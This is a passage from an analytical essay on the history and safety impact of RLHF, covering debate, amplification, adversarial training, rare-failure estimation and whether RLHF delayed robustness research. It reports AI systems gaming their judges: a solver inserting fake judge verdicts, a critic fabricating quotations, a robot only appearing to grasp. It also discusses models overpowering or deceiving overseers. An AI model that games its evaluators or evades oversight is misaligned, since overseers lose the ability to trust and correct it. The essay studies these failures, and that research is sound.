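The first critic agreed that the argument also applied to learning from demonstrations, but expected reinforcement learning to grow much more and its effects to become stranger. Reinforcement learning did grow that much, though most of the growth has been in training on automatic checks.

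Christiano did accept one reason to think imitation is safer. An imitator won't deliberately do something its demonstrators wouldn't do, whereas a system trained on ratings may find creative and harmful ways to get high ratings. The simulated robot of 2017 is a harmless example. It only appeared to grasp its object, which nobody demonstrating the task would have done.

A later exchange in the thread shows where such creativity comes from. Suppose a system has gone once from B to a very good result, once from A to a middling one, and once from A through B to a bad one. Some reinforcement-learning methods estimate how promising each situation is, so they can find the best plan, which is to go from A to B and then to the very good result, even though the system has never done so. A system that copies its own best-rated attempts has to happen upon that route first. Combining known steps into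 a new plan is a large part of what makes reinforcement learning useful, but it can also produce a trick that no person showed the system.

Developers can also choose a method between imitation and reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly to imitate outputs that labelers had given the top rating, and one commenter argued that repeating this process amounts to reinforcement learning. Repeating it would also bring back some of the danger, since picking the best-rated outputs can lead to overoptimization even without reinforcement learning. Only a model that copies human examples, with no selection by ratings, fully keeps the advantage Christiano conceded.

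How much usefulness a model loses by stopping at imitation depends on the task. In the original reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the imitating model was about as accurate as the one trained on approval, and people caught more of its mistakes, so imitation was better. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text, the imitating model was 23 points less accurate than the one trained on approval, though they thought more careful imitation training could have narrowed the gap. Christiano insisted on comparing the dangers of equally useful models. On that basis he thought RLHF was probably no more dangerous than imitation or prompting, but he called the question complicated, suspected that the differences were small and wanted experiments to settle it.

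He also expected others to use reinforcement learning on language models whatever baseline he chose. He argued that if the method has its own dangers, people are far more likely to avoid them by understanding them than by hoping no one builds it.

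## 2018 to 2026: harder methods built on human feedback, and what they added

If human feedback was a baseline, we would expect researchers to have built other methods on it and checked whether those did better. Human feedback left them needing ways to judge outputs that people cannot judge well unaided, and to prevent catastrophic failures too rare to come up in training.

### Helping people to judge

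In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the model in training answer those, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. If every question splits into four, five rounds give the model roughly the ability of a team with about a thousand people at its lowest level. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried this on five puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a short program did the splitting, so the experiment did not test whether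 people can split up real problems. The model also learned by copying the combined answers, whereas for many important tasks Christiano and colleagues expected to learn a reward from the assisted person's judgments and train the model to maximize it, as in RLHF.

Debate sets two models against each other in front of a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge rewards whichever model said the most useful true things. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, people can settle questions far beyond their own ability. Suppose a model gives a false count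 of the primes below a million. Its count for either the lower or the upper half must also be false, and its opponent points out which. After about 20 halvings, the two disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. To save human time, Irving and colleagues planned to train a reward model on people's verdicts, as in the 2017 experiments, and let it judge most of the debates.

Recursive reward modeling applies RLHF repeatedly, with models trained at one level helping people evaluate the next. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading and scoring whole novels would take a person far too long, so models already trained on human feedback summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. The person uses this help to give feedback for the new model's reward model. The method requires evaluating the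 work to be easier than doing it at every level. The person must also not overlook any aspect of the work, because the new model may do anything with an aspect that nobody scores. Nobody knew whether errors would accumulate across levels. Ten levels would multiply errors by about 58 if each level increased the errors it inherited by half, but would leave only about a tenth of them if each level reduced them by a fifth.

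### Debate in practice

These methods took longer to work than Christiano had expected. By the time he left OpenAI, his team had begun to study simple tasks in which people needed an AI system's help with part of the work. He later wrote in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that debate and splitting up questions needed models about a hundred times as large as Curie, which he had expected to be large enough. If he meant parameters, and Curie had about 7 billion, as outsiders have estimated, those models would be about four times as large as the full GPT-3.

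Results stayed mixed even with larger models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate had helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Some of the benefit probably came from the judge learning the text's contents rather than reasoning better about them. The gains were smaller when the judge could see everything.

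Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people without a hidden text. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic airliners. They then saw a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants heard from a single copy that argued for one answer. This arrangement, called consultancy, stands in for RLHF because the judge hears only from the system being judged. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

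The advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and finished nine points ahead. People who are right 41% of the time when choosing between two answers would get to 50% by guessing at random, which could account for about half of the gain. The consultant also had to argue for the false statement half the time, so anyone who trusted it would have been right half the time. A model trained with RLHF chooses its own answers and may be right much more often. When participants answered a question about a different aspect of the technology, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. Groups did best when they combined their judgments in a weighted vote, going from 45.8% to 65.3%.

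Carro and colleagues found that debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%. That drop may be due to chance. The finding matters because developers already get much of their feedback from AI judges.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of when debate helps such a judge. They also made a fairer comparison, because their models defended only answers they had chosen themselves. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model judged. They scored the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averaged the two, so it could not do well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five model combinations tested and made no difference for the other two.

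In the three successful cases, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. The judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Approving a wrong solution harms training more than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model to produce more solutions like it, whereas a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward. Letting the models reply to each other had no measurable benefit. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the three that benefited were also the most capable, which is consistent with Christiano's finding that small models were not enough.

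### Training with a critic

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers can still be overoptimized. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). In the plain version, the judge read each solution and its approval was the reward. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, while the critic received the rest. The same model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles.

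In the plain version, the solver soon learned to cheat by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and it did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the reward rose while accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the plain version, and stayed near that level as training continued. A model rewarded for answers that matched the correct ones reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who has no correct answers to compare with cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

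The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to penalize criticisms over a set length (150 words at most), which also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic bluffed and made up quotations from the solution. With the weaker judge, letting the solver reply helped. Kenton and colleagues think that a model trained through debate will exploit its judge unless developers restrict the players. Debate training also needed more steps to reach its peak.

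One of their side experiments is directly relevant to RLHF, which relies on comparisons. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it judged one at a time. But the judge was an AI model throughout, and mathematics is a subject in which a judge can find a definite error. Carro and colleagues had human judges but did no training, while Kenton and colleagues trained a model without human judges, so neither experiment shows that a model trained on people's verdicts in debates would do better than one trained with ordinary RLHF.

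*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes debate rules meant to stop a dishonest model from winning with arguments too tangled to check. In the paper, the rules count as successful if training leads the model to answer almost all questions from a given distribution correctly. This is an average-case standard, so even a model that meets it could give a disastrous answer to one question in a billion.

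### Three routes to reliability in the worst case

In February 2018 Christiano surveyed ways to close the second gap, though he did not work on any of them himself. He thought the difficulty of the problem was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might be impossible. To make the problem easier, he considered only malign failures, not failures of competence. He also assumed an overseer considerably smarter than the model, who could recognise a malign failure when shown one. He hoped that amplification would provide this overseer, so his plan for the second gap depended on progress with the first.

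Adversarial training, the first of Christiano's three approaches, may miss some failures however long the search for them goes on. He imagined a case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 20th would take 12 days and the 30th would take 34 years. A search a thousand times faster would find only about ten more failures in the same time, and the world is so much more complex than any training procedure that others would appear there.

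Verification means proving that no input leads to bad behaviour. The proof needs an exact definition of "bad", which nobody can write. Christiano suggested using a model of the overseer as the definition. That model could be far too slow for everyday use, since developers would need it only for the proof. Verification would then turn a slow, reliable system into a fast, reliable one, but developers would first have to make the slow system reliable.

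Transparency means examining the computation inside a model. Christiano was most hopeful about using it to find malign failures, because a model has to use its intelligence to work against people. Training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part is active during training. Researchers might therefore notice the danger while the model handles ordinary training data, without having to find the unusual input that triggers it. He compared this to aliens who breed humans to do mathematics. The humans might solve every problem they are given, but the aliens could look inside their heads and see that they do so only because they expect to die otherwise. But if developers train away every problem their tools reveal, the only problems left may be ones the tools can't detect. Christiano thought a developer who found even one potential catastrophe this way should usually treat it as a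 near miss and seriously rethink the project.

A commenter thought all three approaches were worth pursuing but saw no reason to expect a strong argument that they had found every failure. Adversarial training might find them all, but nobody could know that it had. Verification would need the overseer's judgment far more often than training does, and that judgment takes a lot of resources. Transparency tools might miss failures or show them in a form that people don't understand. Someone replied by questioning whether verification would be so demanding, since a property that is easy to satisfy might also be easy to verify, even when the model's task is hard. This doesn't answer the objection to adversarial training.

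### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried adversarial training in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. Daniel Ziegler, its first author, had earlier worked on OpenAI's first language-model experiments with human feedback. A language model read three sentences of a story and added another, and a smaller model, the classifier, had to reject any new sentence that introduced an injury to a character. Injuries stood in for catastrophes. People can usually recognise an injury, so the experiment could focus on rare failures rather than on the difficulty of judging outputs.

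The classifier first learned from about 166,000 passages that people had labeled. Contractors then tried to write passages that included injuries but that the classifier would accept, which produced 1,492 new training examples. GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks to produce 12,514 more. Contractors wrote the last 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words in a passage and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. The researchers trained a new classifier after each round.

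With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier versions. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so the training apparently removed weaknesses without adding many new ones.

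Adversarial training did not change performance on ordinary stories. In a test on about 100,000 new passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. With so few misses, the test could hardly have revealed any benefit. Both classifiers did so well mainly because the researchers rejected any passage with an injury score above about 0.2%, which threw out about a quarter of the harmless passages. Readers hardly minded the filtering, and chose the filtered continuation over an unfiltered one about 49% of the time.

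The remaining failures tended to be subtler. One passage that fooled the original classifier made clear that a character had lost a hand. In the worst of ten examples that fooled the final classifier, a woman meets her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died. But this comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of a few passages, and the researchers also used the tool to write passages with direct injuries that the final classifier accepted.

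Redwood's cost estimates show how far apart average and worst-case performance can be. Finding one failure of the original classifier by labeling randomly chosen passages would have taken about 30,000 labels and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a failure, which presumably raised the cost to about $16. The researchers would have had to double that time about twelve more times for an attack to take a working year of 2,000 hours, and later doublings may be harder than the first.

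One commenter had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. A member of the team replied that the attack methods had improved more than the defences, and that a larger classifier would learn more from each example. The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive given the somewhat weak results.

The team also suggested how such a filter could be added to a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. If training made the model's outputs acceptable 99.9% of the time, the filter would reject only about one output in 1,000, and generating replacements would add about 0.1% to the computation. A method like RLHF would make the model useful and mostly well behaved, and the filter would handle the rare failures. The team later said that it no longer fully stood by its claims on this point, but the proposal shows what a baseline could contribute to worst-case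 safety.

DeepMind's 2026 debate training was also adversarial, but its critic searched for errors in answers to a given set of questions, whereas Redwood's contractors searched for inputs that would make a model fail.

### Measuring failures too rare to see

Redwood's test could not reliably distinguish a classifier that missed two injuries from one that missed three. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a statistical method that breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops this approach for language models. It is meant for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which take too much computing to estimate by plain sampling.

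The method scores each input by how close the model comes to producing the unwanted output. It estimates how often inputs reach a modest score, then how often inputs at that level reach a higher one, and so on, and multiplies the results. If there are nine levels and the chance of passing each is one in ten, the event has a probability of one in a billion. With 1,000 samples per level, the estimate takes 9,000 samples, whereas plain sampling would need several billion to see the event a few times. The 2026 paper also introduces a way to grade such estimates. An underestimate can hide a real danger, and an overestimate can waste an auditor's time on a false alarm.

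The event in question is still a simple one, that a particular token becomes the model's most likely output, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast whole behaviours. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* defines the general problem as estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

where x is an input drawn from a known distribution, M(x) is the model's output, and C is a check that returns 1 if the output is bad. For a single token, the check is trivial. For a catastrophe, C would have to do the overseer's job thousands of times over, so the first gap reappears inside the second. The estimate also applies only to the distribution that x comes from, and an attacker who searches for bad inputs doesn't draw them from it.

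### Helper models that can be fooled

FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most of these methods share a weakness with RLHF. Nearly all of them use one or more helper models, such as a reward model or an AI debate judge, to train or check the main one. If the main model is rewarded for outputs the helper rates highly, training pushes it to find the helper's errors, and every learned model seems to have errors that a determined adversary can find. FAR AI rated the risk as high for RLHF, debate and recursive reward modeling. It rated amplification by imitation as medium risk and plain imitation as low to medium, because a model that only copies examples gains nothing by exploiting a helper's errors.

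FAR AI trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Another adversary won 76% of the time even when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play. Search improves on a network's first guess, much as amplification improves on a single model's answer, so the result suggests that amplification may not remove a deep enough flaw. FAR AI guessed that the problem had a 20% chance of being solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of being solved afterwards, and a 35% chance of never being solved. It therefore preferred to seek alignment methods that still work when the helper can be fooled.

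A commenter replied that ordinary RLHF needs a reward model that is roughly right about what the current policy actually produces, not one that withstands every attack. When the policy exploits an error, the results appear among the outputs that people rate, and their ratings correct the reward model. On this view, a vulnerable reward model only makes training less sample-efficient, so developers need more human ratings. Larger models had been learning more from each rating, so the commenter expected the problem to shrink, and thought the same reasoning applied to debate and recursive methods. The commenter also thought that direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, should avoid the problem completely, but in 2024 experiments it overoptimized too.

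One of the FAR AI researchers agreed up to a point, but thought the number of ratings needed might be prohibitive. People can keep up if correcting one error also corrects a thousand similar ones, but not if each correction fixes only a single example. The researcher expected the need for ratings to grow once developers wanted models to learn abilities that no person has, rather than just bring out abilities the models already had. The researcher also saw a danger in rewarding the wrong thing even briefly, because training might create a part of the model that works against people, and later corrections might train that part to avoid detection instead of removing it. The commenter doubted that a model exploiting its reward model would lead to anything worse than poor performance, which companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix.

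DeepMind's 2026 experiment gives each side some support. The version without a critic went wrong quickly, as FAR AI would predict, but the researchers never updated the judge, which is the correction the commenter's argument relies on. Adding a critic protected the judge for much longer, but the critic became a second model with an incentive to fool it. Fresh human ratings might have stopped both kinds of cheating in mathematics, where a person can see that a solution contains a fake verdict. They would help much less if the same tricks also fooled people, or if, outside a low-stakes setting, the damage came before anyone could retrain the model.

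## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over whether it delayed work on robustness

Redwood published its injury-filter experiment in 2022, five years after OpenAI and DeepMind first trained systems on human feedback. Critics of RLHF have suggested several ways it may have delayed such work on robustness, but they often don't distinguish between them. *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* similarly complains that people in the wider debate conflate whether RLHF is a promising strategy, whether it won't work and whether it merely advances capabilities.

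The argument that RLHF delayed work on robustness combines four claims. RLHF may give people false reassurance, lend credibility to an approach that cannot work, and hide symptoms that would have forced developers to find deeper fixes. It may also have drawn researchers and money away from robustness. Counting papers and staff could test only the last claim.

### Hidden symptoms

The 2024 essay *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* makes several of these claims most bluntly. Its author grants that the title may not be literally true, since someone else would probably have invented RLHF anyway. He or she also complains that RLHF trains a model to do what looks good to people, and so hides the problems that alignment researchers could otherwise have worked on.

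Christiano had answered this objection in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He agreed that some bad actions look fine, but said researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one with a weak overseer and have a stronger overseer check the results. He thought RLHF made realistic failures easier to produce, because the failures he most wanted to study involve a system misleading or overpowering whoever judges it. He also argued that without RLHF, researchers would have many cruder fixes to try before they reached the interesting problems.

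He also doubted that visible faults lead to deep research. A company that finds a fault RLHF can fix will adopt RLHF then, or patch the fault another way. If a chatbot insulted one customer in a hundred, for example, its owner would be more likely to block a list of rude words than to pay for research into the cause.

Later experiments partly support each side. Wen and colleagues had hurried judges evaluate answers and then checked those answers against correct ones, which is close to the method Christiano described. But in Anthropic's 2025 reward-hacking experiment, training with human feedback hid the problem from anyone who tested the model only in chats. Customers usually cannot examine a model from before its feedback training.

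Christiano had himself described a more specific version of the problem in December 2022, in a written debate with a critic from Conjecture, an AI safety company. He hoped that laboratory demonstrations of AI systems turning on their overseers would persuade companies to slow down. He thought this could fail because training with human raters might suppress such behaviour in systems of up to roughly human ability, so that it appeared only in more capable ones. Researchers could look for the same pattern in weaker systems with weaker overseers. He thought doing so would be especially hard with language models, which have to be clever enough to understand how to overpower an overseer but have also learned from the web what human oversight is like.

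### False reassurance

The 2024 essay is aimed at people who think RLHF has shown alignment to be quite manageable. It describes them as believing that alignment is a trait models have, that people can tell how aligned a model is by whether they like what it does, and that researchers need only increase this trait faster than the model's abilities. Someone who believes this has no reason to work on anything harder while models behave well, and may hinder people who do.

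Christiano's reply to the "false sense of security" objection is the same as his reply about symptoms. He argues that if people had not used RLHF early, they would have used it when they ran into trouble. This addresses what a company does about a particular fault, but not what a polite chatbot leads people to believe about much more powerful systems.

Specialists do not seem to have been reassured. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike discussed tasks too hard for people to judge. Developers can have AI systems help with the judging. They can also train on tasks people can judge and rely on the good behaviour carrying over. Leike called the most extreme version of the second approach, in which a developer collects a lot of feedback and hopes for the best, "the RLHF YOLO story" (YOLO is slang for "you only live once"). Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later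 worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that everyone working on RLHF acknowledged that it probably wouldn't scale to superhuman models.

Politicians and the public may be easier to reassure. A reader of Aschenbrenner's essay argued that believing alignment is solvable is dangerous, because it encourages companies to press on and leads everyone else to think that clever people are dealing with the problem. Aschenbrenner said he had once assumed that plenty of people were working on it because he heard so much about AI risk and the field appeared well funded. If the visible activity of safety researchers reassures people, a successful programme of robustness research would have reassured them too.

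### Credit for an approach that may not work

Christiano raised this objection to his own position. The argument is that if judging an AI's actions and training on those judgments is an impractical way to align it, then RLHF is not a first step towards anything, and working on it obscures a fact that safety researchers should agree on. He said this would be a powerful argument if true, because most of the benefits he claimed would not be real.

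The 2024 essay argues that RLHF did delay work on robustness. Its author expects AI systems to end up fighting one another without human direction. People would be too slow to give feedback in such a conflict, and they could not tell whether an attack would hurt the enemy without also hurting bystanders. The winner might not be anyone who had used RLHF responsibly, and the fight might instead be between one AI system built to run scams and another built to hustle.

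The essay also points out that RLHF can be used for harmful purposes. A social media company could use it to train a moderation model that removes spam accounts, and a spammer could use it to train a model on people's ratings of how human and persuasive its spam sounds. The author thinks the spammer has the easier job, and would measure progress in alignment by whether AI on balance helps or harms society, not by whether people approve of a model's individual actions.

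One commenter replied that countries and companies already fight without becoming perfectly single-minded, and that others tend to unite against anyone who does too much damage. The commenter expected much of this to hold for AI systems too, and did not see why the argument counted against RLHF in particular. Another commenter doubted that Christiano had ever meant RLHF to give machines human values, but thought RLHF could be useful if AI systems' abilities and capacity for deception develop without sudden jumps. This commenter attributed the dispute to different views of AI risk as a whole.

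Besides doubting the arguments about timing and deception, Christiano thought critics had not shown that RLHF couldn't be fundamentally improved. The December 2022 debate suggests the kind of improvement he had in mind, in which one AI system, the planner, makes plans and a second, the supervisor, helps people evaluate them. Both are parts of the same network and learn from the same data, so the supervisor should be able to use what the planner has learned. The critic doubted that the supervisor could assess plans more complex and dangerous than any in its training. Christiano asked what would enable the planner to devise a plan to disempower humanity but prevent the supervisor from recognising it.

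The critic also worried that well-behaved systems would combine with their tools and one another to form a larger system that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that RLHF, adversarial training and research into models' inner workings would not help with this problem.

His answer matters for the charge of delay because adversarial training is one of the main kinds of robustness research. If an argument rules out training and testing models as an approach, it rules out most of that research too. Someone who accepts it can still complain that RLHF delayed other things, such as treaties or a halt to AI development, but has little reason to regret a delay to robustness research.

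### Whether to leave human feedback to companies

RLHF could have drawn people away from robustness even if it was useful. One forum commenter argued, without fully endorsing the view, that AI companies will train their products on human feedback whatever safety researchers do, because they want products that follow instructions. Safety researchers are few, so on this argument they should leave that work to the companies and study the problems it won't solve, such as a system learning to do whatever earns good ratings. Someone replied that safety researchers may approach human feedback differently from companies, and gave Redwood's attempt to reach extremely low error rates as an example.

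Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had made a similar prediction two years before ChatGPT in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He scored ten research areas by how much new work in them would help prevent an extinction-scale catastrophe, and by their neglect, meaning how far technical progress fell short of what was needed. Four of the areas appear here, with scores out of ten.

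| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability (understanding how models reach decisions) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning, which includes RLHF, scored low because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers well enough to sell them products and advertisements. Advertisers had always needed it, so he did not expect it to be neglected. He added that progress in alignment brings powerful systems into use sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them.

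Critch said much the same about robustness, however, arguing that companies cannot release products that fail in new conditions and so have a strong incentive to fix the problem themselves. His scores therefore support the view that safety researchers should have left human feedback to industry, but not that they should have worked on robustness instead.

Christiano challenged this in the comments. He thought Critch was assuming that a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, in which case robustness research only brings the release forward. He found it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company scores reliability and speed, and each score starts at 4 and rises by one point a year. If the company releases the system when the scores add up to 10, the release comes after a year, with reliability at 5.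 If robustness research adds a point to reliability at the start, the release comes after six months, with reliability at 5.5. But if the company waits only for reliability to reach 5, the same research brings the release forward by a year, and the released system is no more reliable.

Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. If he is right, delaying robustness research mostly delays products, whereas on Christiano's model it also makes those products less reliable.

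Both models concern reliability that a company can measure. Christiano described the aim of robustness research as ensuring that a system always has some property when developers can test for it only during training, and he suggested that Critch might be treating this as the easy part. Companies also face less commercial pressure to fix a failure that happens once in a billion uses, since customers may never see it before it does serious harm.

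### Counting the research

Robustness already had too few researchers before RLHF took its present form. In February 2017, four months before OpenAI announced its first results with human feedback, Christiano wrote that the problem was well recognised but looked really hard, and was neglected because machine-learning researchers mostly worked on performance. He thought learning from human judgment, by contrast, was rapidly growing in popularity. RLHF therefore cannot have caused the neglect, though it may have prolonged it. He also wrote there that alignment research lacked time and labour rather than ideas, which implies that his team's years of work on human feedback took both from other alignment research.

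In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) counted papers from around the world, most of them published before RLHF was widely used. They started from groups of papers that cite one another, used keywords to find groups related to safety, and read samples to check them. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

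| Count | Robustness | Interpretability | Learning from human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya, worldwide, to about 2021 | 6,154 (40%) | 5,004 (33%) | 4,039 (27%) |
| Delaney and colleagues, three companies, 2022 to 2024 | 10 (13%) | 19 (24%) | 31 (39%) |

The earlier count has three robustness papers for every two on learning from people, and the later count has three papers on human feedback for every one on robustness. The counts cover different people and different subjects, so the change is weaker evidence that work was diverted from robustness than it appears. Most of the earlier robustness papers are about adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a school bus altered so slightly that a person sees no change but a classifier labels it an ostrich. Most of the earlier papers on learning from people are about robots, many of which copied demonstrations. Neither group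 of papers has much to do with whether a language model would act against its users.

The later figure for human feedback also includes much more than RLHF. Delaney and colleagues put debate, amplification and feedback from AI systems in that category, so some of the 31 papers describe methods that Christiano hoped RLHF would make possible. One reader objected that the category included almost any work on post-training. The researchers also assigned each paper to a single category even if it fitted several. Moving five papers from human feedback to robustness would have raised the share for robustness from 13% to 19%.

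Companies may also do more robustness research than they publish, because a paper on defences can help attackers. Delaney and colleagues therefore looked at companies' incentives as well as their papers. They named three subjects as likely to progress slowly without outside support, and robustness was not one of them. The three were deliberately building small examples of misaligned models, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and systems that are safe by design.

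*Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. But it groups fine-tuning and learning from human or AI feedback under "alignment", so a rise in that category could come from safety research or from ordinary product development. The collection also begins after OpenAI had applied RLHF to language models.

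Staff figures are rougher. Aschenbrenner thought an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers was plausible, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. He put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven, in a company of about 400. His quick tour of the field, which he believed covered a good majority of the work, included RLHF, attempts to extend it, interpretability and two kinds of theory, but had no entry for robustness. That fits Christiano's description from 2017, though an overview of safety problems co-written by Dan Hendrycks notes that adversarial robustness is well known in the wider machine-learning community. Safety researchers may have neglected it partly because so many others were studying a version of it.

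### What a delay would look like

Detecting a delay would require tracking research at the same organisations from before 2017 until well after 2022, using the same research categories throughout. If RLHF diverted effort, robustness research should have grown more slowly in organisations that adopted RLHF than in similar ones that did not, and the slowdown should have begun when they adopted it. There should also be people who left robustness research to work on human feedback, or who say they would otherwise have chosen robustness.

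A fall in the share of papers about robustness would not be enough to show that RLHF delayed the work. If an organisation publishes 10 robustness papers out of 50 one year and 15 out of 120 a few years later, the share drops from 20% to 12.5% even though the number of robustness papers has grown by half. That could easily happen if the success of RLHF brought money and recruits into safety research generally.

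None of the counts above follows the same group in this way. Toner and Acharya show that the number of robustness papers began to rise sharply around 2017 and grew quickly in the United States and China from 2018 to 2020. Robustness research therefore did not stall worldwide in the first years of RLHF, but there was little reason to expect it to, because few researchers outside OpenAI and DeepMind were working on RLHF then.

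Christiano and Daniel Ziegler both worked on human feedback at OpenAI before they contributed to Redwood's project, so in this case RLHF supplied people to robustness research. But RLHF could also have delayed their work on robustness by several years, if they would otherwise have started it in 2017.

The field was so small that a serious loss of robustness work might be hard to detect. If 30 of the 300 researchers in Aschenbrenner's estimate spent three years on human feedback and would otherwise have worked on robustness, the loss was 90 person-years. That is less than four months' work for the whole field, but more than two years' work for the robustness researchers if there were only 40 of them. Recruiting one in a thousand of the 100,000 people in machine learning would have added 100 researchers, more than three times the 30 diverted. RLHF's effect on recruitment, whether positive or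 negative, could therefore easily outweigh any diversion.

Another explanation for the shortage of robustness research is that early models were too weak. The malign failures that worried Christiano require a model that can plan, so researchers in 2018 would have had to study substitutes, as Redwood later did with injuries in stories. Christiano also misjudged how large a model debate would need, which shows that starting early doesn't always help. He came closest to accepting that RLHF had diverted effort from robustness when he conceded that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others.

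Commercial demand complicates the comparison further. After ChatGPT, it would have drawn people to human feedback even if no safety researcher had ever worked on the method. But it also gave companies a reason to study jailbreaks, since attackers try to get around a chatbot's refusals. The available figures are not enough to separate these effects. They are consistent with a delay of a year or two in the work of a few dozen specialists, but they don't show that one happened.

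### What Christiano still wanted from the research

Christiano defended only some work on RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he listed the kinds of work he still wanted, provided each project helps with an important failure. A cheaper way to collect ratings of holiday recommendations, for instance, would improve RLHF but would not obviously meet that condition.

He was keen on cases where there is good reason to think a model knows something it isn't telling people, or knows what they want and does something else. Even ordinary untruths would be worth fixing if researchers could show that the model knew the truth. He also wanted researchers to create small laboratory versions of the failures they most feared. For example, a weak AI system might behave well under a weak overseer for a long time, then overpower it as soon as it could.

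A commenter compared this to research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano replied that a weak system defeating a weak overseer does not make a real takeover more likely. He accepted that some related experiments carry risks, such as training a model on tasks similar to dangerous ones to find out how close it is to dangerous abilities. He said that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work, both because they are attached to it and because those who worry least are most likely to do it. He therefore thought outsiders should have some oversight.

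The first item on his list was robustness when developers cannot train on examples from actual use, or when they care about failures too rare to appear in the training data. The second was getting correct answers to questions that people cannot easily judge and that nothing else can check. Researchers might give people better tools, or study how well training on questions with checkable answers carries over to questions without them. He thought solving the tractable parts of these problems would give a good chance of aligning AI modestly more capable than humans and make the remaining problems easier to work on.
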